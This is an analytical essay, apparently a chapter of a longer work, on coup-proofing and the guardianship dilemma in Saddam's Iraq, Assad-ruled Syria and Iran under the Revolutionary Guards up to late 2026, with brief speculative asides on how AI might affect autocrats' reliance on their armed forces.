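Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980, and in some places its troops outnumbered the defenders by up to six to one. Revolution and purges had left many Iranian units at half strength or less. Even so, Iraqi armour halted when it met light resistance, and the city of Khorramshahr held out for about a month. It fell only after Saddam sent in a special forces brigade and the Republican Guard brigade, both of which had just been given hurried training in street fighting. Iraq suffered about 8,000 casualties in the battle, and the Guard then returned to Baghdad. By mid-1982 Iran had retaken most of its territory, rejected a ceasefire and invaded Iraq.

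Saddam changed little at first. He began to promote officers who had fought well, but he also reportedly ordered the execution of as many as 300 senior officers for poor performance. The Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War* reports that until 1985 he conscripted about 30,000 of the roughly 135,000 men who came of age each year, to avoid losing control at home. Army and air force commanders still could not deal with each other directly. In 1984 Iranian troops built a 17-kilometre pontoon bridge through the marshes, and Iraqi aircraft did nothing to stop them.

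Two defeats in 1986 were harder to ignore. In February Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Gulf, after the Popular Army soldiers who held much of it fled within two days. Republican Guard counterattacks failed. In May Saddam sent four divisions to seize the Iranian border town of Mehran, which he hoped to exchange for Faw. The commander, Adin Tawfiq, wanted to take the heights above the town, but Saddam refused, apparently because this would have required elite troops that he wanted to defend Baghdad. Iranian forces took the heights and attacked from there. Tawfiq's request for air support had to go through Baghdad, and approval arrived after his troops had retreated. Saddam recalled Tawfiq and is believed to have had him executed.

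By April 1986, officers were openly blaming Saddam, and a Hungarian diplomatic report from Baghdad described commanders who demanded a free hand. After meetings with his generals in July 1986 and March 1987, Saddam gave them much of what they wanted, mainly for the Republican Guard, which grew from about seven brigades in 1986 to 25 to 28 by the end of the war. The army's best officers moved into it, and incompetent friends and relatives of Saddam lost their commands. Guard units left the front to train day and night on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Many political officers went home, the constant rotation stopped, and commanders could make more decisions in the field and cooperate with other services. Five regular divisions also received better training.

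Saddam still kept the Guard outside the army's chain of command, and he tightened his hold on the civilian government. Talmadge dates the Special Republican Guard to this period and reports that most of its men came from the old, more trusted Guard. If so, Saddam replaced his bodyguard just as he turned the previous one into a field army. Quinlivan dates the new force to after the 1991 Gulf War, which would mean Saddam took a bigger risk in 1986. But he never left the capital unprotected. Even in 1980, part of the original Guard brigade returned to Baghdad while the rest fought in Khorramshahr.

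In April 1988 Iraq recaptured Faw in a single rapid battle. Four more offensives by July drove the Iranians back across the border, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire on much the same terms Iraq had offered in 1982.

Talmadge credits the new practices because the units that adopted them fought much better than before, while Iraq's population, culture and form of government hardly changed between 1986 and 1988. But other conditions did change. Iran had removed the general who planned its victory at Faw, and the US Navy badly damaged the Iranian fleet the day after Iraq retook the peninsula. Iraq also used chemical weapons, as it had for years. The military historian Kenneth Pollack stresses that the late offensives followed detailed scripts, which suggests that Iraqi officers were still not improvising much. The new practices therefore explain the Guard's improvement better than they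 explain Iran's collapse.

As soon as the war ended, Saddam dismissed much of the Guard leadership that had helped to win it, but he did not shrink the Guard. In August 1990 the Guard invaded Kuwait without the knowledge of the army's chief of staff, by his own account.

### The uprising of 1991 and the invasion of 2003

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. Defeated soldiers near Basra then rebelled against the regime, and the revolt spread north through Shiite towns at about 100 kilometres a day. Kurds in the north also rebelled. Many foreign observers expected a coup within months.

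Baghdad stayed quiet during the revolt. Two to four Republican Guard brigades were in the area, another division was forming there, and coalition aircraft do not appear to have attacked them. The police stayed at their posts and the government kept supplying food. Elsewhere, the Guard crushed the revolt with great violence. Rebels had killed surrendered officials and their families, which may have pushed wavering supporters back towards Saddam.

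The regime also survived because the coalition chose not to march on Baghdad, so Saddam's forces had to defeat only poorly armed civilians and broken army units.

According to a senior Guard officer, Saddam then told the armed forces to put the security of the regime first, regional threats second and another American-led attack last. Several coup attempts failed in the 1990s, including at least one by members of the Republican Guard. Saddam created further militias, which took equipment from the army and made it harder for the army to recruit, according to an account in the NZ Herald. In 2001 he put his younger son, Qusay, in charge of the Republican Guard.

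These arrangements badly hampered the defence against the American-led invasion of March 2003. Saddam did not allow the Republican Guard into Baghdad or let the army have maps of the city. The commander of the Special Republican Guard said afterwards that he had never coordinated with any other unit. Senior officers had stopped meeting even socially, for fear that the security services would suspect a plot. In 1998 Saddam had divided the country into four regions under loyal Baathists. A former naval officer with no experience of large land forces had to coordinate the defence of one of them.

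The Joint Center for Operational Analysis concludes that Saddam's greatest fear was an internal revolt, even after American tanks had crossed the border. He left bridges standing so that his troops could reach the rebels he expected, and spared the oilfields because he expected to need the income. The invasion toppled his regime in about three weeks, although he had never lost power to his own officers in 24 years as president.

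### Was Saddam fixed on enemies at home?

Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, traces Iraq's improvement late in the war to a change in Saddam's view of the threats around him. Talmadge's 2016 article generalises this into a theory that rulers organise their armies against whatever most immediately threatens the regime. Fear of a coup often comes first, and even a severe foreign threat may displace it only slowly and in part. Saddam's record is consistent with this: he took six years of war to loosen his controls, dismissed the commanders who had succeeded and met an invasion with forces that were not allowed to talk to each other.

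The delay after 1982 is not conclusive evidence, because Saddam also faced real danger at home, with five assassination attempts in 1981 and two more in 1982.

Saddam probably made the concessions of 1986 because he feared Iran more than a coup. They are ambiguous evidence of this, though, since the generals' anger was an internal threat, and a ruler who cared only about coups might have given them a free hand to calm them down. But such a ruler could have bought them off or dismissed them, and either would have been safer than putting Iraq's ablest officers in charge of some two dozen well-armed brigades. The dismissals after the ceasefire suggest that Saddam had understood the risk all along.

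This interpretation fits both theories of the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev expect generals to be safer in a serious war. Paine expects rulers to put competence first when an enemy would destroy the whole elite, and a senior Iranian leader had publicly called the removal of Saddam's regime a war aim.

Saddam did not expect the Americans to remove him from power in 2003, so the events of that year do not count against Talmadge's theory, which is about the threats a ruler perceives. He believed that France and Russia would prevent an invasion, and that if one came, the Americans would stop once they had suffered heavy losses or occupied the south. But the theory could fit almost any behaviour if scholars inferred a ruler's fears from his actions. In a 2016 article, Talmadge tries to avoid this problem by estimating the risk of a coup in advance, from the strength of a country's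 political institutions and its history of conflict between soldiers and governments. Neither changed much in Iraq during the war with Iran, so these indicators explain why Saddam took so long to change course better than they explain why he eventually did. Overall, he seems to have responded to foreign threats only when they were very large and he could no longer deny them.

The two interpretations lead to different predictions about how a ruler would use a new source of power. If he is preoccupied with internal rivals, he will use it against possible plotters whatever is happening abroad, and entrust it to relatives or a special guard. If he responds to the greatest threat he sees, he may give it to capable commanders during a dangerous war and take it back afterwards.

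Iraq's oil money was a modest example of such a windfall. Saddam and his allies had purged the army and given relatives key posts before the military expansion of 1977 to 1979, which left the ground forces twice as large as in 1973. Saddam, who had ambitions beyond his own safety, invaded Iran a year later. Quinlivan argues that parallel forces make this sequence possible, because a ruler with a reliable guard can risk keeping a large army for use abroad.

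After 1988, when Iran was no longer an urgent danger, Saddam turned on the officers who had defeated it. This suggests that an autocrat might do the same if decisive AI removed only foreign enemies.

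## Syria under the Assads: a protected regime that collapsed

Quinlivan counts fifteen successful coups in Syria between 1949 and 1970, three of them in 1949. The last one brought Hafez al-Assad, an air force commander and defence minister, to power in November 1970. He ruled until he died in 2000, and his son Bashar ruled until December 2024. No coup removed either of them. Bashar lost power to rebels who took the main cities in eleven days while most of his army stopped fighting.

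### How Hafez al-Assad ended the coups

France, which governed Syria between the world wars, recruited officers mainly from minorities. After independence, officers from different communities formed factions that plotted against one another, and the winners often purged the losers as a group. Kurdish officers lost their influence after a coup in 1954, Sunnis after another in 1963, and Druze after their own failed coup a few years later. By 1970 Alawites held nearly all the main posts, so Assad owed much of his community of trust to purges that others had begun.

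He then built up a parallel military, as the Baathists were doing in Iraq. It began with the Defence Companies, commanded by his brother Rifaat, which guarded airfields and important buildings in and around Damascus. Other loyalists commanded the Special Forces and the Republican Guard. Assad also kept the army's 3rd Armoured Division close to the capital under a trusted general, and it became known as the "anti-coup" division. When Syria bought modern T-72 tanks, the units around Damascus got them first and passed their older tanks to the troops facing Israel.

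Several intelligence agencies watched the army and each other. Assad gave most of his orders by telephone, and perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to call him. Officers' private lives depended on the regime too. Kheder Khaddour describes Dahiet al-Assad, a military housing estate near Damascus. When Hafez died in 2000, many officers there sent their families back to their home villages until Bashar's succession was certain.

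### The president's brother

Hafez had a severe heart attack in November 1983. He formed a committee to run the country and a second, secret one of military commanders, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria*. Rifaat saw a chance to succeed him. The Defence Companies had four brigades in Damascus, more than any other force there. In November 1984, the Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian exile is back, but. . . not as before* put their peak strength at 60,000 to 70,000 men, including reserves. The men earned twice the normal army wage, and Rifaat paid part of it himself, so they had reason to be loyal to him as well as to the president.

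In February 1984 Rifaat placed his troops around the capital, where the Special Forces, the Republican Guard and parts of the 3rd Division faced them for weeks. The sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to quit the Defence Companies. At the end of March, Rifaat sent his men into the city in force. He backed down after Hafez drove without an escort to his brother's guarded house and, according to the Middle East Intelligence Bulletin, confronted him in front of their mother, whom Hafez had flown in.

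Country Studies' *1982 - 1987 Political Developments*, a US Library of Congress account, describes a second attempt in May, after Hafez had a relapse. Rifaat's men surrounded the broadcasting stations in Damascus, and a week of fighting with the Special Forces in Latakia killed nine officers and about 200 soldiers. In February Rifaat may only have wanted to be first in line if his brother died, but the May episode looks more like a coup attempt.

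Hafez then sent Rifaat abroad, together with the commanders of the Special Forces and the 3rd Division, who had just saved Hafez but were strong enough to challenge him as Rifaat had. While they were away, Hafez cut the Defence Companies to between 15,000 and 18,000 men, halved their pay and put them under the regular army command. He also assigned each army division to its own sector of the country, a system that the Carnegie Endowment's *Strength in Weakness* (2016) traces to this crisis. A division commander could do much as he liked inside his sector, and many grew rich there, but the president could play the commanders off against each other.

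The crisis shows the guardianship dilemma inside a single family. Putting his brother in command of the strongest guard force did not make it safe, and Hafez survived because he had other forces. This fits De Bruin's finding that rival forces do more to defeat coups than to discourage them.

### Desertion without mutiny

Protests against Bashar al-Assad began in March 2011, and the regime's violent response led to a civil war. *For Money or Liberty?* (Ohl, Albrecht and Koehler, 2015) cites an estimate of up to 100,000 deserters by July 2014. Desertion and casualties reduced the active forces by almost 60%, from 295,000 in spring 2011 to 120,000 three years later.

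Ohl and colleagues distinguish desertion (leaving without permission) from defection (joining the other side). Most of the roughly 90 former soldiers and officers they interviewed had deserted alone. One had told fifteen fellow Sunni soldiers of his plan, and only one went with him. Almost 80% of the interviewees said they had not trusted their immediate superior even in March 2011. The regime offered bounties for information about possible deserters and encouraged suspicion between sects, so soldiers could not safely discuss leaving, let alone plan a mutiny.

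The officers who defected were also the ones the regime could most easily do without. Up to 3,000 mostly Sunni officers defected in 2011, but the Carnegie Endowment's study found that this did little damage, because real orders already went through relatives, business partners and fellow Alawites. At least 70 high-ranking officers had announced their defection by March 2013, many of them from logistics or other support branches. Florence Gaub noted for the Carnegie Endowment (2014) that they did not bring their units with them. The Republican Guard and the 4th Armoured Division, where nearly 80% of officers were Alawites, stayed loyal.

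The regime replaced its missing infantry with militias while continuing its coup-proofing. It gave the militias mostly light weapons and left the heavy ones with the army. One militia in and around Homs had attracted as many as 30,000 fighters by mid-2013. After it quarrelled with army units, the regime banned members over 35, and the militia shrank to fewer than 5,000 fighters. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah supplied much of the remaining fighting power.

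Corruption helped hold the officer corps together, because a colonel who defected would lose his income from bribes and stolen fuel. It also let soldiers buy leave and never come back. In 2016 corruption looked like a source of strength, and the Carnegie study described the army's resilience as accidental.

### Eleven days

On 27 November 2024 the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham and its allies attacked from Idlib, in the north-west. Aleppo, the country's second city, fell within about two days and Hama on 5 December. Assad fled to Moscow, and the rebels entered Damascus on 8 December. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army*, which relies largely on a senior Alawite officer who served in the Aleppo command, puts the attackers at 20,000 to 30,000 and the government troops at 60,000 or more.

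Many of the army's units were far below strength. Reuters' *How Assad's army collapsed in Syria* describes Farhan al-Khouli, a conscript who earned about $40 a month and sometimes spent all of it on food. His outpost should have had nine soldiers but had three, because others had bribed their officers to let them go. An Iraqi militia commander knew of a 30-man platoon with eight men present. A soldier told New Lines Magazine that even a Republican Guard brigade near Damascus had shrunk from about a thousand men to fewer than half that by September. Some of the shortage was deliberate. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army*, by the researcher Gregory Waters, reports that the government discharged nearly 25,000 reservists between 2023 and May 2024 as it tried to move to a volunteer army.

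These accounts come from different people and agree closely, so there is little doubt that the units were well below strength. But the shortage of men cannot fully explain the collapse. More than 30,000 government troops regrouped near Hama, where they outnumbered the rebels approaching from Idlib, and they still lost the city.

False reporting made matters worse. General Saleh al-Abdullah, who commanded the army's main reserve near Aleppo, boasted that he could retake any lost position, though New Lines Magazine's source says he had little real control. A colonel who complained about corruption told Reuters that a military court had questioned him more than once. New Lines Magazine's *How Syria's Dictatorship Lost the War of Information* describes more than 14 intelligence branches that hid information from each other and filled their files with confessions obtained by torture. Greitens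 found much the same problem in fragmented security services elsewhere.

Yet the regime knew an attack was coming. The Aleppo officer says his command had expected one in November or December, and that Military Intelligence had correctly identified its route while other agencies insisted on different ones. The army built no new defences. Its leaders also rejected a proposal to attract more men by offering deserters an amnesty. The government's main failure was therefore not acting on the warnings it had, and false reports seem to have been a secondary cause of its collapse.

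Assad also gave his subordinates false information. Hours before he fled, he told about 30 army and security chiefs that Russian help was on its way, a commander who was present told Reuters (2024). Moscow had refused to help, according to an opposition leader quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

The loss of foreign support best explains why the army collapsed when it did. Russia was fighting in Ukraine, while Iran and Hezbollah had suffered heavy losses in their conflict with Israel. The officers who spoke to Reuters said that Iranian advisers and their allies had run much of the Syrian army's operational command. Many of the advisers left in the spring of 2024, and most of Hezbollah's men had left by October. The Syrian command centre no longer worked well without them. Russian aircraft still bombed the rebels, but there was no effective ground force to take advantage of the strikes.

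Waters compares this with February 2020, when Turkey attacked government forces in the same region. Those forces fought for eight days largely without Russian air support and lost more than 400 men, but mostly held their lines. So the lack of air support alone probably did not cause the collapse in 2024. The comparison does not show how much the other foreign help mattered, because several things changed in between. Inflation had destroyed the value of soldiers' pay, and many veterans had left. On Russian advice, senior officers had also stopped leading from the front, where nearly 800 of them had died by the end of 2013. When the 2024 attack came, small units in the countryside west of Aleppo had to decide for themselves whether to stay.

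### Going home

Khouli's commander called him on 27 November and told him to stand and fight. He switched his phone to airplane mode, put on civilian clothes, dropped his rifle and walked south. When he looked back, other soldiers were doing the same.

A plotter has to approach other people, any of whom may report him, but a deserter can leave on his own. Each man who goes also makes it easier for the next. Suppose ten soldiers guard a hill. The first will run as soon as he hears that the enemy is near, the second once one man has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on, so all ten will run. If the second man is slightly braver and waits until two have gone, only the first leaves. A small loss of morale can therefore make an army that has held for years disappear in a week. Soldiers can desert in this way without talking to each other, which the regime's informers and rival agencies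 had made dangerous.

Some soldiers left because their superiors told them to. AFP's *Assad's final moments in Syria* reports that troops in Hama assured a colonel that the city was secure, and two hours later were ordered not to fight and to move to Homs. *Syrie : Récit de l'effondrement de l'armée syrienne* (Naba, 2026) describes soldiers who were told to go home and ask no questions, after their senior officers had left the country.

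It is harder to explain why the senior commanders gave up, since the regime still had loyal troops who could have defended Damascus for a while. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, argues that Assad had broken an unspoken agreement with the Alawites, who had lost tens of thousands of men for him and grown steadily poorer. By the end, more than 30,000 young Alawite men were avoiding conscription, according to New Lines Magazine. Sayigh suggests that the commanders gave up when they saw that Assad could no longer get help from abroad. This is plausible, but there is little evidence of what they said to him in the last days.

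Syria in Transition (2024) goes further and treats the loyalists' passivity as complicity in a coup. Assad's fall was not a coup under the definition used here, because the people who seized power came from outside the state. The commanders seem to have withheld their effort without organising anything. They did not take power to save the regime, as Egypt's generals did when they eased out President Mubarak in 2011. Sayigh attributes this to the Syrian army having no political life independent of the Assads. If so, coup-proofing had made the ruler more secure at the expense of regime security, because it left nobody able to replace him and keep the regime going.

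### What coup-proofing left open

Quinlivan wrote in 1999 that the military threatens a regime only by actively opposing it, but that the security services must do their work if the regime is to survive. This is reasonable when the army faces a coup by somebody else. But in 2024 the threat to Assad was a rebel army, and his soldiers' passivity was enough to bring the regime down.

Coup-proofing still worked as the Assads intended, and no officer overthrew them in 54 years. But it did little to make anyone fight for them, and some of its methods, such as rivalry between commanders, made fighting harder. In the months before the attack, Abdullah had displaced another general, Suhail al-Hassan, from command of the main reserve. During the battle for Hama, some commanders were ordered to withdraw while Hassan was ordered to hold, and government battalions briefly fought each other. Sanctions,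 inflation and the wars of Syria's allies may have contributed more to the collapse, and they had little to do with coup-proofing.

Julian Waller, writing for the Modern War Institute, warns against generalizing from Syria, because few autocracies depend so heavily on foreign help. Iran had provided up to $50 billion over a decade. The collapse shows that guards can bring a ruler down without plotting against him, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

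Some of the failures came from what people wanted or feared. Soldiers ran because they were hungry, frightened and badly paid, officers sold leave and hid their weakness, and commanders would not die for a ruler who seemed about to fall. A force without soldiers would not have these problems, though whether AI could let a ruler do without soldiers is a separate question. Other failures did not depend on the soldiers' motives. Syria was short of money, its equipment was old, and its communications were compromised. It also relied on foreign states for weapons and planning, and those states had other wars to fight.

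The regime got bad information partly because frightened officers lied and partly because the agencies kept their records on paper and could not reliably tell people apart. Military Security once held an engineer for six months because he had the same name as a wanted man.

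## Iran: a parallel army that came to dominate the state

Iran's forces kept fighting after an air strike killed the supreme leader on 28 February 2026, whereas Syria's commanders gave up while Assad was still in Damascus. A new supreme leader took office within days, and the regime was still in power nine months later. Iran's strongest force, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began as a militia to protect a new government from its own army.

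### Why the revolutionaries wanted a second army

The revolution of 1979 replaced Iran's monarch, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, with an Islamic republic led by a cleric, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini. That February, the Shah's generals ensured the revolution's success by declaring the army neutral, but Khomeini's followers still distrusted the army. The Shah had picked its commanders, and many officers had trained with Americans. Khomeini's followers feared that officers might repeat something like the coup of 1953, when officers with American and British backing overthrew the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, and restored the Shah's power.

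Some left-wing groups wanted to dissolve the army. Khomeini kept it, partly because he needed it against Kurdish rebels, but his government executed senior generals and purged about 12,000 people from the armed forces by September 1980. In May 1979 he also created the Revolutionary Guards. In July 1980 the regime uncovered a conspiracy by officers to fly from Nojeh air base and bomb Khomeini's home. The plotters were arrested before they could act, but the conspiracy seemed to confirm that the army was dangerous.

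Under the new constitution, the army defends Iran's independence and borders, while the Guards protect the revolution and its achievements. Khomeini called for a popular militia of twenty million people, which became the Basij, a volunteer force that recruits through mosques, schools and workplaces. The Guards took over the Basij in 1981 and, during the war with Iraq, sent its volunteers, many of them teenagers, into mass attacks. In 1985 Khomeini ordered the Guards to form their own ground, air and naval forces, which made them a complete second military.

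The army now has about 350,000 ground troops and the Guards about 150,000, which gives Iran a score of 1.7 on the index of ground forces described earlier. That is close to 2, the score for two equal forces, at which Böhmelt and Pilster found the fewest coup attempts. The score understates the Guards' strength, because they also control Iran's ballistic missiles and are mainly responsible for security in Tehran.

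The Revolutionary Guards select recruits for their religious and political commitment rather than their family. This gives them a far larger pool than Saddam Hussein had, since his tribe was too small to fill his guard. But men who join to defend a revolution may have their own opinions about who should lead it.

### Contracts, spies and politics

After the war with Iraq ended in 1988, the government gave the Guards' engineers reconstruction contracts, and their construction arm, Khatam al-Anbiya, became one of the country's largest contractors. In 2009 a consortium linked to the Guards agreed to pay nearly $8 billion for just over half of the state telephone company. *‘They are calling the shots’* (Stephen 2026) describes extensive Guards interests in energy, construction and infrastructure. According to an article in the *Security and Strategy Journal*, the supreme leader and the Guards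 also control Iran's oil revenue and charitable foundations with billions of dollars in assets.

This wealth can both threaten and protect the leader. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler keeps a dangerous general loyal by cutting his resources, which is harder when the general has his own income. But officers who own a large part of the economy also have a lot to lose if the regime falls.

Ali Khamenei, who succeeded Khomeini in 1989, also expanded the Guards' intelligence branch into a full organisation after mass protests over the 2009 presidential election. Hossein Taeb, a cleric, led it, and it operated alongside the existing intelligence ministry. Rival agencies are a common form of coup-proofing, but here one of them belonged to the country's most powerful armed force. Khamenei kept some checks on the Guards by appointing their commanders, placing clerical representatives in their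 units and having a separate counter-intelligence body watch their officers.

The Guards' political influence also grew. During student protests in 1999, 24 Guards commanders wrote to the reformist president, Mohammad Khatami, that their patience was running out. One of the signatories, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, later became speaker of parliament, and other former Guards became ministers and governors. Svolik argues that a ruler who relies on soldiers to put down mass opposition has to give them resources and influence that they can use against him. Khamenei depended on the Guards and the Basij to put down protests in 2009, 2019 and 2022.

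### The killings of January 2026

Protests broke out in late December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian call them the largest since 1979. They note that the AI street cameras the regime had installed to enforce the women's dress code did not keep millions off the streets. The regime stopped the protests by shooting people. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, reported that the Guards and the Basij did most of the killing, mainly on 8 and 9 January. According to The New York Times, Khamenei had ordered officials to crush the protests by whatever means they needed. The government had regained control by 19 January, though smaller protests resumed in February.

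Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. HRANA, a US-based group that documents abuses in Iran, compiled a list of names. Time magazine published a total from hospital records, and Iran International cited leaked reports from the Guards' intelligence service.

| Who counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official total, with 2,986 names published |
| HRANA | 7,007 | Named deaths, with another 11,744 cases under review |
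| Doctors' figures in Time | 30,304 | Records of civilian hospitals for 8 and 9 January |
| Iran International | 36,500 | Leaked official reports |

HRANA's figure is best understood as a minimum. It includes 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 207 members of the security forces and 76 people who took no part in the protests. The higher estimates could be right, but outsiders cannot check them. Iran International did not publish the documents, according to Al Jazeera. The hospital total came from Amir Parasta, a German-Iranian surgeon, who also gave a lower figure of 25,654 for a longer period. The total of more than 30,000 from doctors who spoke to The Guardian depends on their estimate that officials had registered fewer than one death in ten. Even the government's figure is at least twice 1,500, the highest estimate for the 2019 crackdown.

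No unit of the Guards, the Basij or the army is known to have joined the protesters, and there is no reliable count of individual deserters. The Shah's son, Reza Pahlavi, said in the summer of 2025 that about 50,000 officials and soldiers had registered on his platform for defectors, but nobody outside his movement confirmed this, and no defection on that scale followed. The government shut down nearly all internet access in January, which would have hidden many smaller refusals to take part in the crackdown. Any such refusals were too few to stop it. On HRANA's figures, more than 30 protesters died for every member of the security forces who died.

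The regime may still have doubted its own men. It brought in foreign Shiite militias, whose members had no relatives in the crowds. A former interior ministry official told Iran International that preparations had begun in 2022 and included choosing positions for snipers and training men psychologically to kill. These precautions could mean that commanders feared their men would refuse orders, or only that they expected a very large uprising.

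### The leader dies and the regime continues

The American and Israeli attack of 28 February killed Ali Khamenei and an estimated 40 officials, including senior Guards and intelligence figures, according to RUSI's *Missing Intelligence*. Within three weeks Israel had also killed national security secretary Ali Larijani, the commander of the Basij and the intelligence minister, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Israel goals in Iran war differ, Gabbard and Ratcliffe confirm* (2026). An interim council took over the day after Khamenei died. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba as supreme leader.

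Mojtaba had served in a Guards battalion as a teenager and later worked in his father's office. Sleiman (2026), in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, writes that four men with Guards backgrounds reportedly pressured the Assembly to choose him and in some cases threatened its members and their families. The four were Ghalibaf, Taeb, the former Guards commander Mohammad Ali Jafari, and Ahmad Vahidi, a former head of the Guards' foreign operations.

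If the reports are true, members of a force created to protect the leadership helped to select the leader. This was not a coup, because the previous leader was already dead and they removed nobody from office. A database of coups would therefore record nothing for Iran in March 2026, and studies that measure the danger from a guard only by counting coups would miss this kind of power.

Ali Khamenei's death was a complete failure of ruler security, but regime security held, at least in the sense that the same institutions and much the same ruling group stayed in power. In more than 36 years as leader, he never lost power to his own officers, and his coup-proofing was never meant to stop foreign missiles.

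Syria's regime, by contrast, disappeared along with its ruler. This may be partly because the Assads' commanders owed their positions to a family, while the Guards had their own institutions, businesses and official mission, none of which depended on Ali Khamenei being alive. After the killings in January, the Guards also had reason to fear what a new government would do to them. Many Guards officers probably saw both the protesters and the foreign attackers as a threat to the whole elite, the kind of enemy that Paine expects a capable army to fight.

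The war was also an easier test of loyalty than the one Syria's army failed. Bombing killed commanders, but no rebel army was advancing on Iranian positions, so soldiers had no obvious side to join and less reason to run. Jafari had also reorganised the Guards into provincial commands in 2008, partly so that they could keep operating if an attack cut them off from Tehran, whereas Saddam had done nearly the opposite in the early 1980s.

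A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but it did not last. By December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to most shipping.

### Do the Guards now rule?

On 10 August Mojtaba Khamenei's website announced six military appointments, listed in *Iran's supreme leader appoints 6 new military commanders* (杨, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

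| Officer | New post |
|---|---|
| Ali Abdollahi | Chief of staff of the armed forces |
| Kioumars Heydari | Deputy chief of staff of the armed forces |
| Ahmad Vahidi | Commander of the Guards |
| Mostafa Izadi | Deputy commander of the Guards |
| Ali Azmaei | Commander of the Guards' navy |
| Hossein Taeb | Commander of the Basij |

Heydari came from the regular army and the other five from the Guards. Two of the five, Vahidi and Taeb, were among the men who had reportedly pressured the Assembly. The chief of staff oversees both the army and the Guards, so a Guards officer now outranked the commanders of the army, which the Guards were created to balance. The same month, Mojtaba chose Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards during the war with Iraq, to run the Supreme National Security Council.

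CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 December that the Guards were in charge of Iran and could remove Mojtaba if they disliked what he was doing (Rudaw, *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran*, 2026). Under the constitution, only the Assembly of Experts may dismiss a leader. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures quoted in Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026) also think the Guards may dominate the main decisions. Israeli officials told Perry that Mojtaba was badly wounded, while Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, says he is in perfect health. Mojtaba has not appeared in public since he took office.

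Azizi (2026), in *Tehran Games*, disagrees and argues that Mojtaba is consolidating power by promoting hardliners close to him. On this view, Rezaei is his representative. Rezaei has since given conservatives posts overseeing energy, food and infrastructure, areas that the elected president's government would normally manage. Stephen points out that these appointments could mean either that the security establishment is taking over or that Mojtaba is extending his control through people he trusts. He also notes that Ratcliffe did not reveal the intelligence behind his claim.

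The August appointments don't settle the question. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, describes them as closing gaps left by the war. It takes little power to fill a dead man's post with someone the Guards already respect. Better evidence would be the Guards accepting Mojtaba's dismissal of a popular commander against their wishes, or openly refusing one of his orders. Neither seems to have happened yet.

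Ratcliffe's claim that the Guards could remove Mojtaba is easier to believe than his claim that they make the decisions. They have most of the force in the capital, and Mojtaba has no comparable force of his own. But a group that could overthrow a ruler may still generally obey him. The Guards also need a supreme leader, and the constitution requires him to be a religious jurist, so a general cannot simply take the job. Mojtaba's religious credentials for the post improved slightly when an influential group of clerics in the city of Qom recognised him as a marja, one of the highest religious authorities in Shiite Islam.

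Within the Guards, Vahidi, Rezaei and Ghalibaf also have their own followers and ambitions, and they would have to agree on a replacement before removing anyone. Al Nuaimi (2026), in *Iran's next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, argues that the Guards are redefining who belongs to the inner circle, and expects the next challenge to come from people they have pushed out. A leader can play powerful commanders against each other, as Hafez al-Assad did, though Mojtaba will find this difficult if he really can't meet them in person.

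### Stronger or weaker?

In June 2026 Narges Bajoghli and Vali Nasr argued in Foreign Affairs that the war had produced a more confident Iran that had learned new ways to fight and govern. Mina (2026), in *Survival Is Not Strength*, accepts that the regime is resilient but replies that this doesn't prove it has public support or a better strategic position. Mina thinks it increasingly depends on coercion and surveillance. In an interview with Raufoglu, *The Islamic Republic Is Weaker Than It Wants The World To Believe*, Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute goes further and sees the growing repression as a sign of weakness.

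The regime passed a severe test. In March the American intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, described it as intact but largely degraded (Morgan 2026, *Iran Regime ‘Intact but Largely Degraded,’ Intelligence Director Gabbard Says*). The regime also showed that it could block the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, and this gives it bargaining power.

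Events since June, however, have supported Mina's view. The memorandum that Tehran presented as a victory has broken down, and Ratcliffe expects the blockade to end Iran's oil export income by the end of December. His forecast deserves some caution because he represents a government at war with Iran, but Iran's negotiators are demanding an end to the blockade. The regime now has less money and a narrower ruling group, and it has killed thousands of its citizens. It is probably weaker than in 2025, though its security forces still obey orders.

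### A protector with interests of its own

Khomeini created the Guards because he feared the army. To make them reliable and effective, he and Ali Khamenei gave them heavy weapons, their own income and their own spies. By 2026 the army was no longer the main threat to the leadership, but nothing was strong enough to balance the Guards. This danger is easy to overlook if coups are the only concern. The guardianship dilemma had shifted from the army to the Guards, and it could arise with any protector that a ruler cannot replace, perhaps including AI systems.

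The Guards have not needed a coup to gain from this, and McMahon and Slantchev's model helps to explain why. Suppose they are so strong that a coup would succeed 95% of the time (s = 19), and that attempting one reduces their payoff by 0.3. They are also fighting an enemy as strong as they are (T = 19), so whoever is in charge survives the war half the time. A coup is then worth 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.175. Loyalty is worth half of *b*, their share of the benefits under the existing leader, so they stay loyal as long as *b* is above 0.35.

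If peace reduces the outside threat to 1, a coup becomes worth about 0.60, and the leader has to give the guard a share of at least 0.63 to keep it loyal. The numbers are invented, but a leader may be able to stay in office under a dominant guard by handing over much of the state, and may have to hand over more when the war ends. Mojtaba's appointments since August look a little like such concessions.

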